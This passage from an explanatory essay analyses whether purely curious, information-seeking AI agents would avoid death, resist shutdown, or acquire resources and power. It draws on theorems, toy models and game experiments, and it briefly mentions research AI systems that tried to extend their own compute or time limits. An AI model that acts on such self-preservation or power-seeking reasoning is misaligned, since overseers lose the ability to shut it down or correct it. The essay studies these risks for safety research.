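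Empowerment also concerns observations, so turning a camera can count as control even if nothing else in the world moves. Rhinehart and colleagues tested an empowerment-seeking agent in their three worlds. It looked at the moving objects somewhat more often than a random agent did in two of the worlds, but it didn't learn to control them.

### Does curiosity itself lead to power-seeking?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent may seek power out of curiosity, not only to collect reward. They start from Self-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that predicts its own actions instead of searching every possible plan.

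Earlier work proved that, under suitable conditions, Self-AIXI eventually does as well as the best policy on average. Hayashi and Takahashi add to Self-AIXI a penalty for the KL divergence between the best policy, π*, and the agent's prediction of its own actions, ζ. A real agent could not calculate this penalty directly because it doesn't yet know π*. They then assume the divergence shrinks to zero. The earlier proof doesn't establish this, because two equally good policies can choose different actions.

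The link to empowerment comes from a standard method of estimating it. A decoder looks at an outcome and guesses which actions led to it. Variational empowerment is the estimate that the decoder provides:

variational empowerment = mutual information − the decoder's error.

Hayashi and Takahashi treat ζ as the decoder and π* as the correct answer, so the agent's penalty becomes the decoder's error, which is also a KL divergence. This step is an interpretation, not a proof. A decoder infers actions from the outcome they caused, whereas a policy chooses actions before the outcome is known.

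Even if one accepts that step, the derivation doesn't show that a universal agent maximises empowerment. A smaller error brings the estimate closer to the mutual information but doesn't increase the mutual information. An agent locked in its cell could have a decoder with no error and still have no empowerment. Or suppose that the four-button panel gives a reward only for the red lamp. The agent's best policy is to press the same button every time, so the mutual information between its choice and the lamp is zero. The same agent would leave the panel for a room with a single button if that button gave more reward.

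The argument about curiosity rests on an example in which two regions offer the same short-term reward, but one gives the agent more actions and more information. Hayashi and Takahashi point out that an agent seeking empowerment would prefer the region with more of both. That is true, but the example shows little about curiosity because the region with more actions also has more to learn. Given a choice between a familiar panel of buttons and a fixed telescope, an agent seeking empowerment would take the panel, while an agent seeking information would take the telescope.

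Hayashi and Takahashi, who report no experiments, treat reducing uncertainty and keeping options open as parts of one drive. They extend their warning to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. They want to distinguish their argument from the instrumental one, which is that such a scientist might seek power because power would help it learn.

### How the measures compare in games

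Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared these quantities across everything a set of agents did in games, including what the learning agents did during training. They recorded seven agents in each of three Atari games and five in *Minecraft*, which gave 26 agent-game pairs and 2.1 billion steps in total. They shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels so they could count how often one image followed another.

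From these counts, they calculated the entropy of the images each agent saw (input entropy), its information gain about which images follow which, and its empowerment. Input entropy and information gain had a correlation of 0.95. Empowerment had a correlation of 0.66 with input entropy and 0.55 with information gain.

The theory predicts this near-match between entropy and information in worlds with little randomness. In more than 80% of cases in these games, the same image and action always led to the same next image. The correlation would probably be lower in a noisy world. Four of the 26 pairs also involved agents that never did anything and so scored close to zero on most of the measures, which tends to raise all the correlations.

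In *Minecraft*, an agent that acted at random scored higher on both input entropy and information gain than an agent trained for curiosity. Matusch and colleagues suggest this was because swinging the camera around produces many different images.

The empowerment scores give some idea of whether curious agents take control. Matusch and colleagues measured how much an agent's chosen actions affected the next image, which is the empowerment it actually used rather than the larger amount it might have had. The table gives the results in bits per step. Its two curious agents received no reward from the game.

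| Agent | *Breakout* | *Seaquest* | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Minecraft* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Curious, inverse-dynamics features | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.38 | not tested |
| Curious, random network distillation | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Trained on the game's reward | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Curious agents had more control than agents acting at random in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Minecraft*, about the same in *Breakout*, and less in *Seaquest*, where the agent trained on the game score had by far the most. The curious agents sought prediction errors or unfamiliar images, so these results don't show what an ideal information-seeking agent would do. Control was also measured only one step at a time, so an agent that picked up a key would get no credit for the doors it could open later.

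## Do curious agents try to stay alive?

A curious agent has a reason to stay alive, since it can't learn after it stops running. But curiosity can also lead it into danger, and an agent with nothing left to learn loses nothing by dying.

### Mortal agents

In the standard theory, an agent can't die because the process that chooses its actions lies outside its environment. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let agents rewrite their own code, which the environment could read but not change. Such an agent can die in the sense that it can turn itself into a program that no longer pursues its goal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the code.

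For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. This agent explores a little, because knowing about dangers helps it avoid them, but in some environments it stops exploring. Suppose it believes that an action would delete its code for one step and then restore it. If it is confident enough, it never takes that action again, so it would never find out if the danger had passed.

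The reward-seeking agent can end up behaving exactly like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau considered a simple case where the only possible change to the agent's code turns it into a "simpleton", a program that repeats one action forever and sets the delusion box to show zeros. While its code is intact, the agent does best by setting the box to show the maximum reward, so it receives a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact. This is the survival agent's utility function. The agent can still watch the world for threats while doing this. The argument applies to an agent that already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

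The prediction-seeking agent also becomes much like a survival agent, but using the box blinds it to approaching threats. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box to fake reaching its goal.

The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since a simpleton would not choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau argue that it still can't be reduced to a survival agent. Their example is a closely related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. This agent needs intact code, because a simpleton would see only predictable zeros. But while a survival agent would score 1 at every step in a sealed bunker, the surprise-seeking agent would score nothing once it knew the bunker well, so it has to go out and take some risks. Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge-seeking agent as "somewhat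 more timorous" when it can die, but otherwise unchanged.

Their argument assumes that surprises are hard to find. If the bunker contains a device that tosses four fair coins at every step, the surprise-seeking agent will guess wrong 15 times in 16 for as long as it lives. Its expected utility is then proportional to its lifespan, so it becomes a survival agent. An information-seeking agent would not be satisfied with the bunker, because it would learn nothing from the coins. The choice between rewarding surprise and rewarding information therefore also affects how an agent values its own survival.

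### Game over

The closest experimental counterpart is a study in which Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. Most games signal when an episode has ended, and the learning program then stops counting rewards. Burda and colleagues removed this signal because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent whose only reward is one point for every step it stays alive will get a high score. A reward for prediction error is never negative, so stopping it at death would have given the curious agents a similar bonus for survival.

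Without the signal, an agent that died simply started a new game and went on earning reward. The agents still avoided dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death took them back to a part of the game they had seen many times and could predict well, so it was boring. In *Breakout*, losing the last life replaces a half-demolished wall of bricks with the same full wall that begins every game.

This kind of caution depends on novelty. For example, suppose an agent gets 1 unit of reward per step in a new part of the game and 0.1 on familiar ground, and needs 50 steps to get back after dying. Ignoring discounting, it loses 45 units with each death. Once the new part becomes familiar too, dying no longer reduces its reward. If rewards stopped at death, the agent would instead lose all the reward it could have gotten afterward, even on familiar ground.

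Pathak and colleagues reported something similar in *Super Mario Bros.* a year earlier. Their agent learned to kill or dodge enemies and got more than 30% of the way through the first level with no reward except curiosity. They suggested that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, and that this part soon stops being interesting. But Burda and colleagues note that earlier experiments of this kind overlooked the end-of-episode signal, which may explain some of the agent's caution.

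When Pathak and colleagues moved the agent to the third level, it covered an average distance of 319 using what it had learned on the first. After more training on the third level with curiosity as the only reward, the distance fell to 98. The agent had reached a point it couldn't get past, and everything before that point had become familiar, so it received almost no reward and its skills decayed. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. Distance isn't a direct measure of survival, but a curious agent's ability to stay alive could presumably decay in the same way.

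An agent can also explore poorly because it avoids dying too strongly. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues compared agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* whose curiosity reward stopped at "game over" with agents whose reward carried on into the next game. The agents whose reward carried on found more rooms, and one of their runs reached 21 of the 24 on the first level. The researchers imagine a player, Alice, who wants to try a tricky move that might lead to a secret room. She might never try it if she believed that all her future enjoyment would end with the game, when in fact she would only have to replay the beginning.

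### Dancing with skulls

Curiosity led some agents to seek out danger. Burda and colleagues noticed this in agents trained on both the game's score and a novelty reward from random network distillation. Once an agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept playing near things that could kill it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stood between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents did similar things in *Pitfall!*, possibly because dangerous situations are hard to get into, so they make up little of an agent's past experience and stay novel for longer. In one recorded game, the novelty reward rose sharply when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and several times when the agent lost a life.

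Whether seeking novelty helps an agent survive depends largely on the environment. In many games, the agent has to stay alive to see anything new, but the simulated humanoids that jumped off a cliff did not have to. Berseth and colleagues found that adding a novelty bonus to a game's own reward generally made agents do significantly worse in *Tetris*, where the only reward was a penalty for losing, and in a *Doom* scenario full of fireballs.

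*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) later tested information gain instead of novelty, in a grid with walls, deadly lava and ice on which an agent couldn't control where it ended up. Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered more of the grid than any other agent. It also often risked death, because it kept returning to the ice to learn how the ice behaved and slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death.

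They conclude that the information-seeking agent mistook randomness for something it could learn. That may be right, but two other things probably contributed. First, even an ideal agent needs many visits to estimate the odds on a slippery square, but only one to learn a square that always behaves the same way. Second, death only ended an episode, so the agent could die repeatedly and keep learning. If it had expected death to end its learning, it would have had more reason to avoid the ice.

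Death poses a further problem for a trained agent, which gets no direct feedback from it. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) addresses this by adding a separate intrinsic reward, modelled on the early development of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. In a simulated street scene, the agent learned from this reward to avoid fatal situations. So at least some researchers think an exploring agent needs something like fear as well as curiosity.

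### Curiosity killed the cat

In the game experiments, a dead agent gets another life. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies what happens without that assumption.

Their theorem is about reward-seeking agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal. Let V^π be the discounted reward that an agent with policy π can expect from its current situation onward, scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward at every step. Let V* be the best value available from the same situation. The requirement is that, in every computable environment,

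V* − V^π → 0 with probability 1.

The theorem also needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, which is that the true environment offers no way to receive nearly maximal rewards forever. The agent may still get the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as its value doesn't approach 1. Without this assumption, an agent that had found such a heaven could reasonably stop exploring.

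If both conditions hold, then by the theorem, any event E will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring forever, and from it some plan of a fixed length would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε > 0. If E is the agent's destruction, then either something destroys the agent or it eventually runs out of recurring opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose all those opportunities without losing most of its abilities. They compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that a patient can do harm even with a pen.

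The proof doesn't depend on any particular definition of destruction. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the reader could define it as whatever history of events would convince the reader that the agent had been destroyed.

The main step in the proof is the "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation recurs for ever, then with probability 1 the agent carries out any given computable plan, of any fixed length, from that situation infinitely many times.

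To see why, suppose the plan is to pull a red lever, and the agent keeps passing the lever but stops pulling it after n pulls. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until pull n + 1, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that pull, so it can't tell the two environments apart and behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, pulling the lever is worth 1, but the No Heaven assumption keeps the value of what the agent does instead from approaching 1, so the gap never closes. Since the second environment is also computable, the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, which contradicts the starting assumption. The agent must therefore pull the lever infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend this to longer plans by adding one step at a time.

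The theorem follows quickly. If each pull has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n pulls is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which shrinks to zero as n grows. At a risk of 1% per pull, the chance of surviving 500 pulls is about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that approach the best value only on average over time. For those agents, destruction either happens or stops being accessible with any regular frequency.

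### How much does the theorem prove?

The lemma relies on very strange possibilities, such as a lever that does nothing 500 times and then opens the gates of heaven. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reader objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they don't need to test everything. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that even under more realistic uncertainty, an agent must either risk destruction or give up some knowledge, and perhaps some good policies with it.

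The objection seems right about what a sensible agent would do, but it doesn't refute the theorem. An agent doesn't have to be asymptotically optimal. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing out. Similarly, AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring when the chance of a benefit gets too small.

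Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of ½. The second gives nothing at first, but at some unknown step it might start giving a reward of 1 and continue for ever. The agent initially assigns a probability of ½ to this never happening, and it discounts rewards by 10% per step. At the start, a single try of the second action is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying. Suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. It is now 99% sure that the second action will never give a reward, and another try is worth at most 0.46, so it sticks with the first action from then on. It misses a lot of reward if the second action would have started giving 1 at step 101, but it also avoids any other effects the second action might have.

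Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given their theorem, but Bayesian planning doesn't guarantee it. In the online discussion, Cohen notes that nearly every policy is the best one under some universal prior, so how much a Bayesian agent explores depends on the prior its designer chose. He prefers to leave exploration to a trusted person, and the paper proposes an agent that does so.

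### Why a pure knowledge-seeker can avoid traps

The theorem is compatible with the proof by Orseau and colleagues that the information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, because the two results concern different goals. Asymptotic optimality does not penalize falling into a trap, but an information-seeking agent that falls into one loses everything it could otherwise have learned.

The proof of the Try Everything lemma doesn't carry over to knowledge-seeking agents either. An environment can give an agent the maximum reward forever, but it can't give endless information to an agent whose prior has finite entropy. And an agent that is sure a lever has a 1% chance of killing it learns nothing by pulling the lever again. Leike and Hutter call knowledge-seeking agents strongly asymptotically optimal, but that guarantee holds only in deterministic environments, with value measured in information.

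Exploring for information doesn't protect an agent by itself. Inq and a similar reward-seeking agent, BayesExp, explore the same way as the information-seeking agent, but according to Cohen and colleagues, both still end up destroyed or incapacitated, whether or not there is a heaven to find. This is probably because they explore in bursts and plan each burst separately. When they plan a ten-step burst, they ignore what they could learn at step eleven. If this is right, the information-seeking agent avoids traps because it plans far ahead, and a short-sighted version would fall into them.

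### A dangerous experiment

Suppose an information-seeking agent can learn 10 bits safely, at 1 bit per step. It can also perform a dangerous experiment that takes one step and yields 3 bits, but which has a probability of 0.2 of killing the agent just after it sees the result. If the agent does the dangerous experiment first, it expects

3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 bits.

If it leaves the experiment until last, it gets all 13. Each bit it learns beforehand adds 0.2 bits to the total, because that bit is no longer at risk:

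| When the agent does the dangerous experiment | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Never | 10 bits |
| First | 11 bits |
| After learning 5 of the safe bits | 12 bits |
| Last | 13 bits |

The agent therefore postpones the experiment and then performs it, as it did with the lever that might jam the machine. It would do the same if dying prevented it from seeing the result, because the experiment would then be worth 2.4 bits at the end.

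The agent values staying alive exactly as much as the information it still has to learn. If it had to do the experiment first, it would give up to 2 bits to remove the danger. Halfway through the safe bits, it would give up 1 bit, and after learning them all, it would give up none. A survival agent, by contrast, would never do the experiment.

A heavy discount on future information can also lead the agent to take the risk early. If each step's information counts for 5% less than the previous step's, the agent still does best by leaving the dangerous experiment until last. At 10%, it does best by starting with that experiment, which gives a discounted total of 7.69 bits, compared with 7.56 if it waits. Its best choice changes at a discount of about 9% per step.

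In the example, the safe information runs out after ten steps. In a world with far more to learn, a patient agent might protect itself for a very long time before it reached the dangerous experiments. Some of those experiments might become safe in the meantime, for instance if the agent learned to build a better shield. If it survived them all and had nothing left to learn, it would have no reason to resist being switched off or to switch itself off, because it would value being alive and being dead equally.

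## Would a pure drive to learn favour acquiring resources and power?

How much an agent learns depends on its resources as well as on how long it survives. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that resources are useful for almost any final goal. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into faster computers, backup systems or defences. Bostrom adds that further resources would become easier and easier to acquire. An agent would only have to build and launch one self-reproducing space probe, which could gradually colonise much of the observable universe, provided nobody else lives there. Expansion would then take so little effort that even a small benefit would justify it.

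Bostrom's argument about resources applies just as well to a superintelligent machine that values scientific curiosity, though he warns against assuming that such a machine would share that value. Better instruments would let it observe more at each step, and a supply of energy would let it observe for longer. Preventing interference would keep its experiments from being spoiled.

Computing power differs from other resources because the theory's ideal agents already have an unlimited amount and so have no use for more. A real agent can overlook a pattern in data it already has, so more computing power could help it learn even without new observations.

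### Ten more readers

Suppose an agent will exist for 100 steps in a world with a fixed number of unknown bits, each as likely to be 0 as 1. It can read one bit per step. Alternatively, it can spend the first 10 steps building ten more readers and then read 11 bits per step for the remaining 90. The number of bits it learns depends on how many there are:

| Unknown bits in the world | Reading from the start | Building first |
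|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 990 |

Building new readers helps only if there are more than 100 bits to learn, because the agent can read 100 without them. The agent also needs time to use them. With a horizon of 10 steps, it would have none left after building. With 11 steps, it learns the same amount under either plan, and from 12 steps onward it learns more by building if there is enough to learn.

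With 50 unknown bits, a patient agent has no preference between the plans. An impatient one may prefer to build first, because it then finishes at step 15 instead of step 50. If each step's information counts for 5% less than the previous step's, building first is worth 27.4 bits and reading from the start is worth 18.5. But the agent learns nothing while it builds, so an extremely impatient agent starts reading straight away. This happens when the discount exceeds about 17% per step, or about 21% with 1,000 unknown bits.

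The amount left to learn also determines how much risk the agent will accept. Suppose building might destroy the agent's only reader, leaving it unable to learn anything more. A patient agent with 1,000 unknown bits would build even if the chance of this were almost 90%, while one with 50 would accept no risk.

Now suppose that each step of building adds one reader and the agent can build for as long as it likes. After b steps of building, it has time to read

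(1 + b)(100 − b) bits.

The number of bits the agent can read peaks at 2,550, when it spends about half its life building. If the world contains only 1,000 bits, 11 steps of building give it enough readers to read them all, and more readers would only save time. How much equipment a patient agent wants therefore depends on how much it has left to learn compared with how much it can already learn in the time available.

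### A limit on learning is not a limit on spending

An agent's expected total information gain can't exceed the entropy of its prior, but this doesn't limit the resources it will use to get that information. Suppose an agent wants to learn 1,000 bits, and each reader it uses makes a mistake one time in a thousand. After reading every bit once, the agent still has about 11 bits of uncertainty. A second reading reduces this to about 2 bits. More readings never reduce it to zero, so the agent can always gain a little from another one.

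Bostrom describes similar behaviour in a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check that there really were 32, as long as it had no better use for them. A pure knowledge-seeker values only information, so it would give up anything else to gain the last fraction of a bit.

A single question can also take a lot of resources to answer. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.1% of the time takes about a hundred times as many tosses as telling it from one that lands heads 51% of the time. An agent that begins with even odds gains at most 1 bit from answering either question.

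Discounting the future doesn't necessarily stop an agent from expanding either. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts exponentially and can't expand faster than light. Today, the agent places almost no value on the resources it would gain from a probe launched 100 million years from now, but it also places almost no value on the resources needed to launch it. When the time comes, the launch can be as worthwhile as earlier ones were. For a knowledge-seeker, this holds only while there is enough left to learn.

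Bostrom would not expect an agent to expand if it lacked the technology to make gathering resources worth the effort, or if it arrived so late that rivals already held everything within reach.

### Do the power-seeking theorems cover a reward for learning?

Several researchers have tried to turn the informal argument into mathematics. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad describes an early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that deals with resources directly. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent adds up how much it values the state of each one. The agent doesn't mind draining resources from a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain any region whose resources would be worth more to it elsewhere.

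Once a knowledge-seeker had nothing more to learn from a region, it would value the region only as a source of materials. But adding up the knowledge available in each region isn't a very good way to measure the total, because regions can contain the same information. If ten regions follow the same unknown 5-bit rule, studying one reveals the rule for all ten, so the agent can gain 5 bits, not 50.

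Later theorems concern what is best for most goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the method with the video game *Pac-Man*. The player can die at once, or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. A utility function can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways. Dying is best in two of them, and staying alive in the other four. The same is true of any three different numbers, so in this sense staying alive is best for most goals.

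Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, applied this reasoning to worlds with a finite number of states, all of them fully visible to the agent. They measure the power of a state s by how well an agent starting there could do on average over many reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the discounted total reward the best policy would collect from s onward, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps per step of delay. If the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, and one with ten such options has a power of 10/11.

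Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, most reward functions favour keeping options open. Most also favour avoiding shutdown if the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. They only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

A reward for learning doesn't fit their framework as it stands, because in that framework each state always gives the same reward. Lever A gives an information-seeking agent 1 bit on the first pull and nothing afterward, even though the machine hasn't changed. Including the agent's record of past observations in the state could solve this. The number of states would still be finite for an agent with a finite lifetime and a finite number of possible actions and observations.

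However, reassigning the rewards could then give the highest one to a state in which the agent has learned nothing. Most of the reassigned functions wouldn't reward learning at all, so the theorem's result about what most of them favour would be weak evidence about the one that does.

The result also depends on what the record contains. Suppose an agent must choose between two panels, each with two buttons, and will press a button twice. Each button on the working panel lights its own lamp, while the broken panel's lamps never light. The working panel can therefore produce four different sequences of lamps, and the broken panel only one. If the agent's utility depends on what it sees, and every sequence has a different value, the best sequence comes from the working panel in four-fifths of the possible assignments. But if its utility can also depend on which buttons it presses, each panel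 offers four different histories and the preference disappears. An information-seeking agent that already understands both panels would be indifferent in both cases, because it would learn nothing from either panel.

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents choose the best policy. Their theorem covers any decision-making method that is retargetable. Roughly, a method is retargetable if every setting that leads to one kind of outcome can be rearranged to produce another kind. If each such setting has n rearrangements that do this, and no two settings share one, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second kind of outcome as to the first.

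In this theorem, an outcome can be a whole history, so rewards can depend on the past. Turner and Tadepalli don't yet see how to apply it to worlds with infinitely many states that the agent only partly observes, and a universal knowledge-seeker has to consider such worlds.

A pure knowledge-seeker's goal is fixed, so it is also unclear which of its settings to rearrange. One candidate is its prior. Suppose one door leads to a room with one box, another leads to a hall with nine, and the agent can go through only one door. It knows the contents of every box but one, and knows which one that is. An information-seeking agent goes wherever the unknown box is. If that could be any of the ten boxes, the agent goes to the hall in nine cases out of ten. This is a tendency to go where there is more to find, which is much weaker than a tendency to take control of those places.

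Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better exploration makes a learning algorithm more retargetable. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one well-known algorithm never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can send it anywhere else. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms might stay in the first room for a key, but swapping the values of the key and a sword farther on would make it fetch the sword. Curiosity could therefore help an agent with some other goal seek power, even if curiosity itself gave it no reason to.

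### A framework that fits better

Tarsney considers an agent that follows a path through a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. An outcome can be a complete history whose utility is the total information the agent gained, so it doesn't matter that the reward from any one source fades.

In this framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does, plus more, an agent that maximises expected utility should not expect to do worse there, whatever its utility function. This includes a knowledge-seeker. In the example with the readers, extra readers can't reduce what the agent expects to learn, since it can leave them unused.

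Tarsney also proves a stronger result, that an agent always strictly prefers a position that widens its options in every direction, unless it values all outcomes equally. He suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to doing this, though he calls the claim an idealisation. The agent with 50 bits to learn is an exception to this claim if it is patient, because it will learn everything whether or not it builds more readers.

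For most agents, the ideal position would be absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A knowledge-seeker fits this poorly because it learns nothing from an observation it was certain to make. It has reason to want control over which questions it can ask, but if it also controlled the answers, it would learn nothing by asking.

Finally, Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that considers three outcomes perfect and one worthless expects a utility of 1 in the first position and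 5/6 in the second. An agent that considers only one outcome perfect and three worthless expects 1/3 and 1/2, so it prefers the second.

Tarsney calls the first kind of agent easy to please and the second hard to please. A knowledge-seeker can be either, depending on how much there is to learn. With 50 bits to learn, it is easy to please and mainly needs to avoid accidents, but with 1,000 it is hard to please, so it would risk its only reader for a chance to build more.

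### Objections to the argument

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of power already imply that it is useful, such as defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his results also show when agents would make sacrifices or take risks to gain power, and that the results cover specific goals such as getting information.

Thorstad summarises a second objection from Gallow. If one assumes little about what agents want, only a few intermediate goals are widely useful: keeping options open, preserving one's current goals and leaving less to chance. Taking power from people doesn't automatically serve any of these. It might even reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

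This is a good objection to predictions about agents with unknown goals, but a knowledge-seeker's goal is known. As in the example with the readers, we can work out whether resources help it learn without asking what most goals would favour. Not everything on Gallow's list suits a knowledge-seeker. For example, an agent that looks for experiments whose results it can't predict has a reason to leave some things to chance.

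In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help many agents from the claim that they would pursue it. For a catastrophe to occur, they would have to pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

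A pure knowledge-seeker has no such values to restrain it. Thorstad's point applies better to a machine that has curiosity as one value among many, which is probably more realistic. He also argues that advanced systems may understand morality well enough to avoid interpreting their goals in disastrous ways. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

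A model's replies in a conversation are weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do, and the prompt did not turn GPT-4o into an agent with a single goal. A knowledge-seeker might understand the moral objections perfectly, since it would want to learn about them too, and still give them no weight. This is possible under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

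Thorstad's next objection concerns the gap between avoiding shutdown and taking over. Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources. The example with the readers closes part of this gap by showing that gathering equipment helps a knowledge-seeker when there is a lot to learn. It doesn't show that anyone else would lose out, because the agent might build its readers from materials that no one wanted.

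Tarsney likewise leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. In his example, a group is ordering a pizza and everyone would happily accept anyone's choice of toppings, so each person has complete power over the order. Power becomes scarce when people want different things and won't give way. A knowledge-seeker would be in that situation if it wanted the same energy or land as people.

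Thorstad also questions whether counting options is sound. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. If sophisticated agents would instead notice that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states is also a poor guide to how they would treat shutdown.

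For an information-seeking agent, the second answer seems right. It would gain 0 bits from a million rooms whose contents it can already predict, and 1 bit from a single room with an unread lever. It would treat a predictable Dreamland as a trap and stay out as long as it had something to learn elsewhere.

Thorstad's last objection is that reassigning an agent's values doesn't show what the agent will do with the values it has. A person who would help an old lady across the street doesn't become more likely to harm her just because there are many ways to harm her. This objection seems correct, and it is why we can conclude so little from the theorems about a pure knowledge-seeker. The case for expecting such an agent to gather resources depends on the direct argument, which is strong if the agent plans far ahead and has far more to learn than its current resources allow.

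### What have curious agents gathered?

The experimental evidence is indirect. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player needs a key to get through the locked doors out of the first room. The agents that Burda and colleagues trained on novelty alone got well beyond that room, so they must have learned to fetch a key. In effect, they gathered a resource that let them see more. But picking up a key also changes the screen, so the agents may have been rewarded for picking it up and not for what it opened.

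*Minecraft* is a more promising place to look, because a player has to collect wood and stone to make tools. Matusch and colleagues found that a curious agent had more control there than a random one, but they measured control by the agent's effect on the next image, not by how much it had collected.

Some AI systems built to do research have tried to extend their own time or computing limits, but nobody had rewarded them for curiosity.

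A direct test would give a curious agent the choice from the example with the readers, between learning now and spending time on something that would let it learn faster later. Experimenters could vary how much there was to learn and see whether the agent stopped building once it had enough equipment. Trained agents might fail to build even when an ideal agent would, because they would first have to discover that ten steps without reward pay off later. An agent that plans ahead in a learned model of its world would be more likely to discover this.

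Csaky proposes experiments along these lines, in which an agent in a grid whose state is partly hidden would divide a limited budget between observing, acting and deliberating. The agent could also have actions that loosen its own limits, for example by widening its senses.

Csaky predicts that the agent will make improvements only until the penalty to its reward exceeds what they add to its learning and control. The prediction would fail if the agent never made improvements despite clear gains, or if it kept making them however large the penalty. In the example with the readers, a patient agent with 1,000 bits to learn would stop building only if each step of construction reduced its reward by more than the equivalent of 89 bits. With 50 bits to learn, any penalty would be enough to stop it.

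## Would a curious superintelligence spare people because they are interesting?

Since 2023, the entrepreneur Elon Musk has argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe would keep humanity because people are interesting. That year he launched xAI, which makes the language model Grok. He is describing a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at almost everything. Such a machine might well want the energy and materials that people use, so his proposal depends on it valuing people as something to study more than it values those resources.

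### The proposal

Elon Musk expected a maximally curious AI to favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this original version of the argument in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

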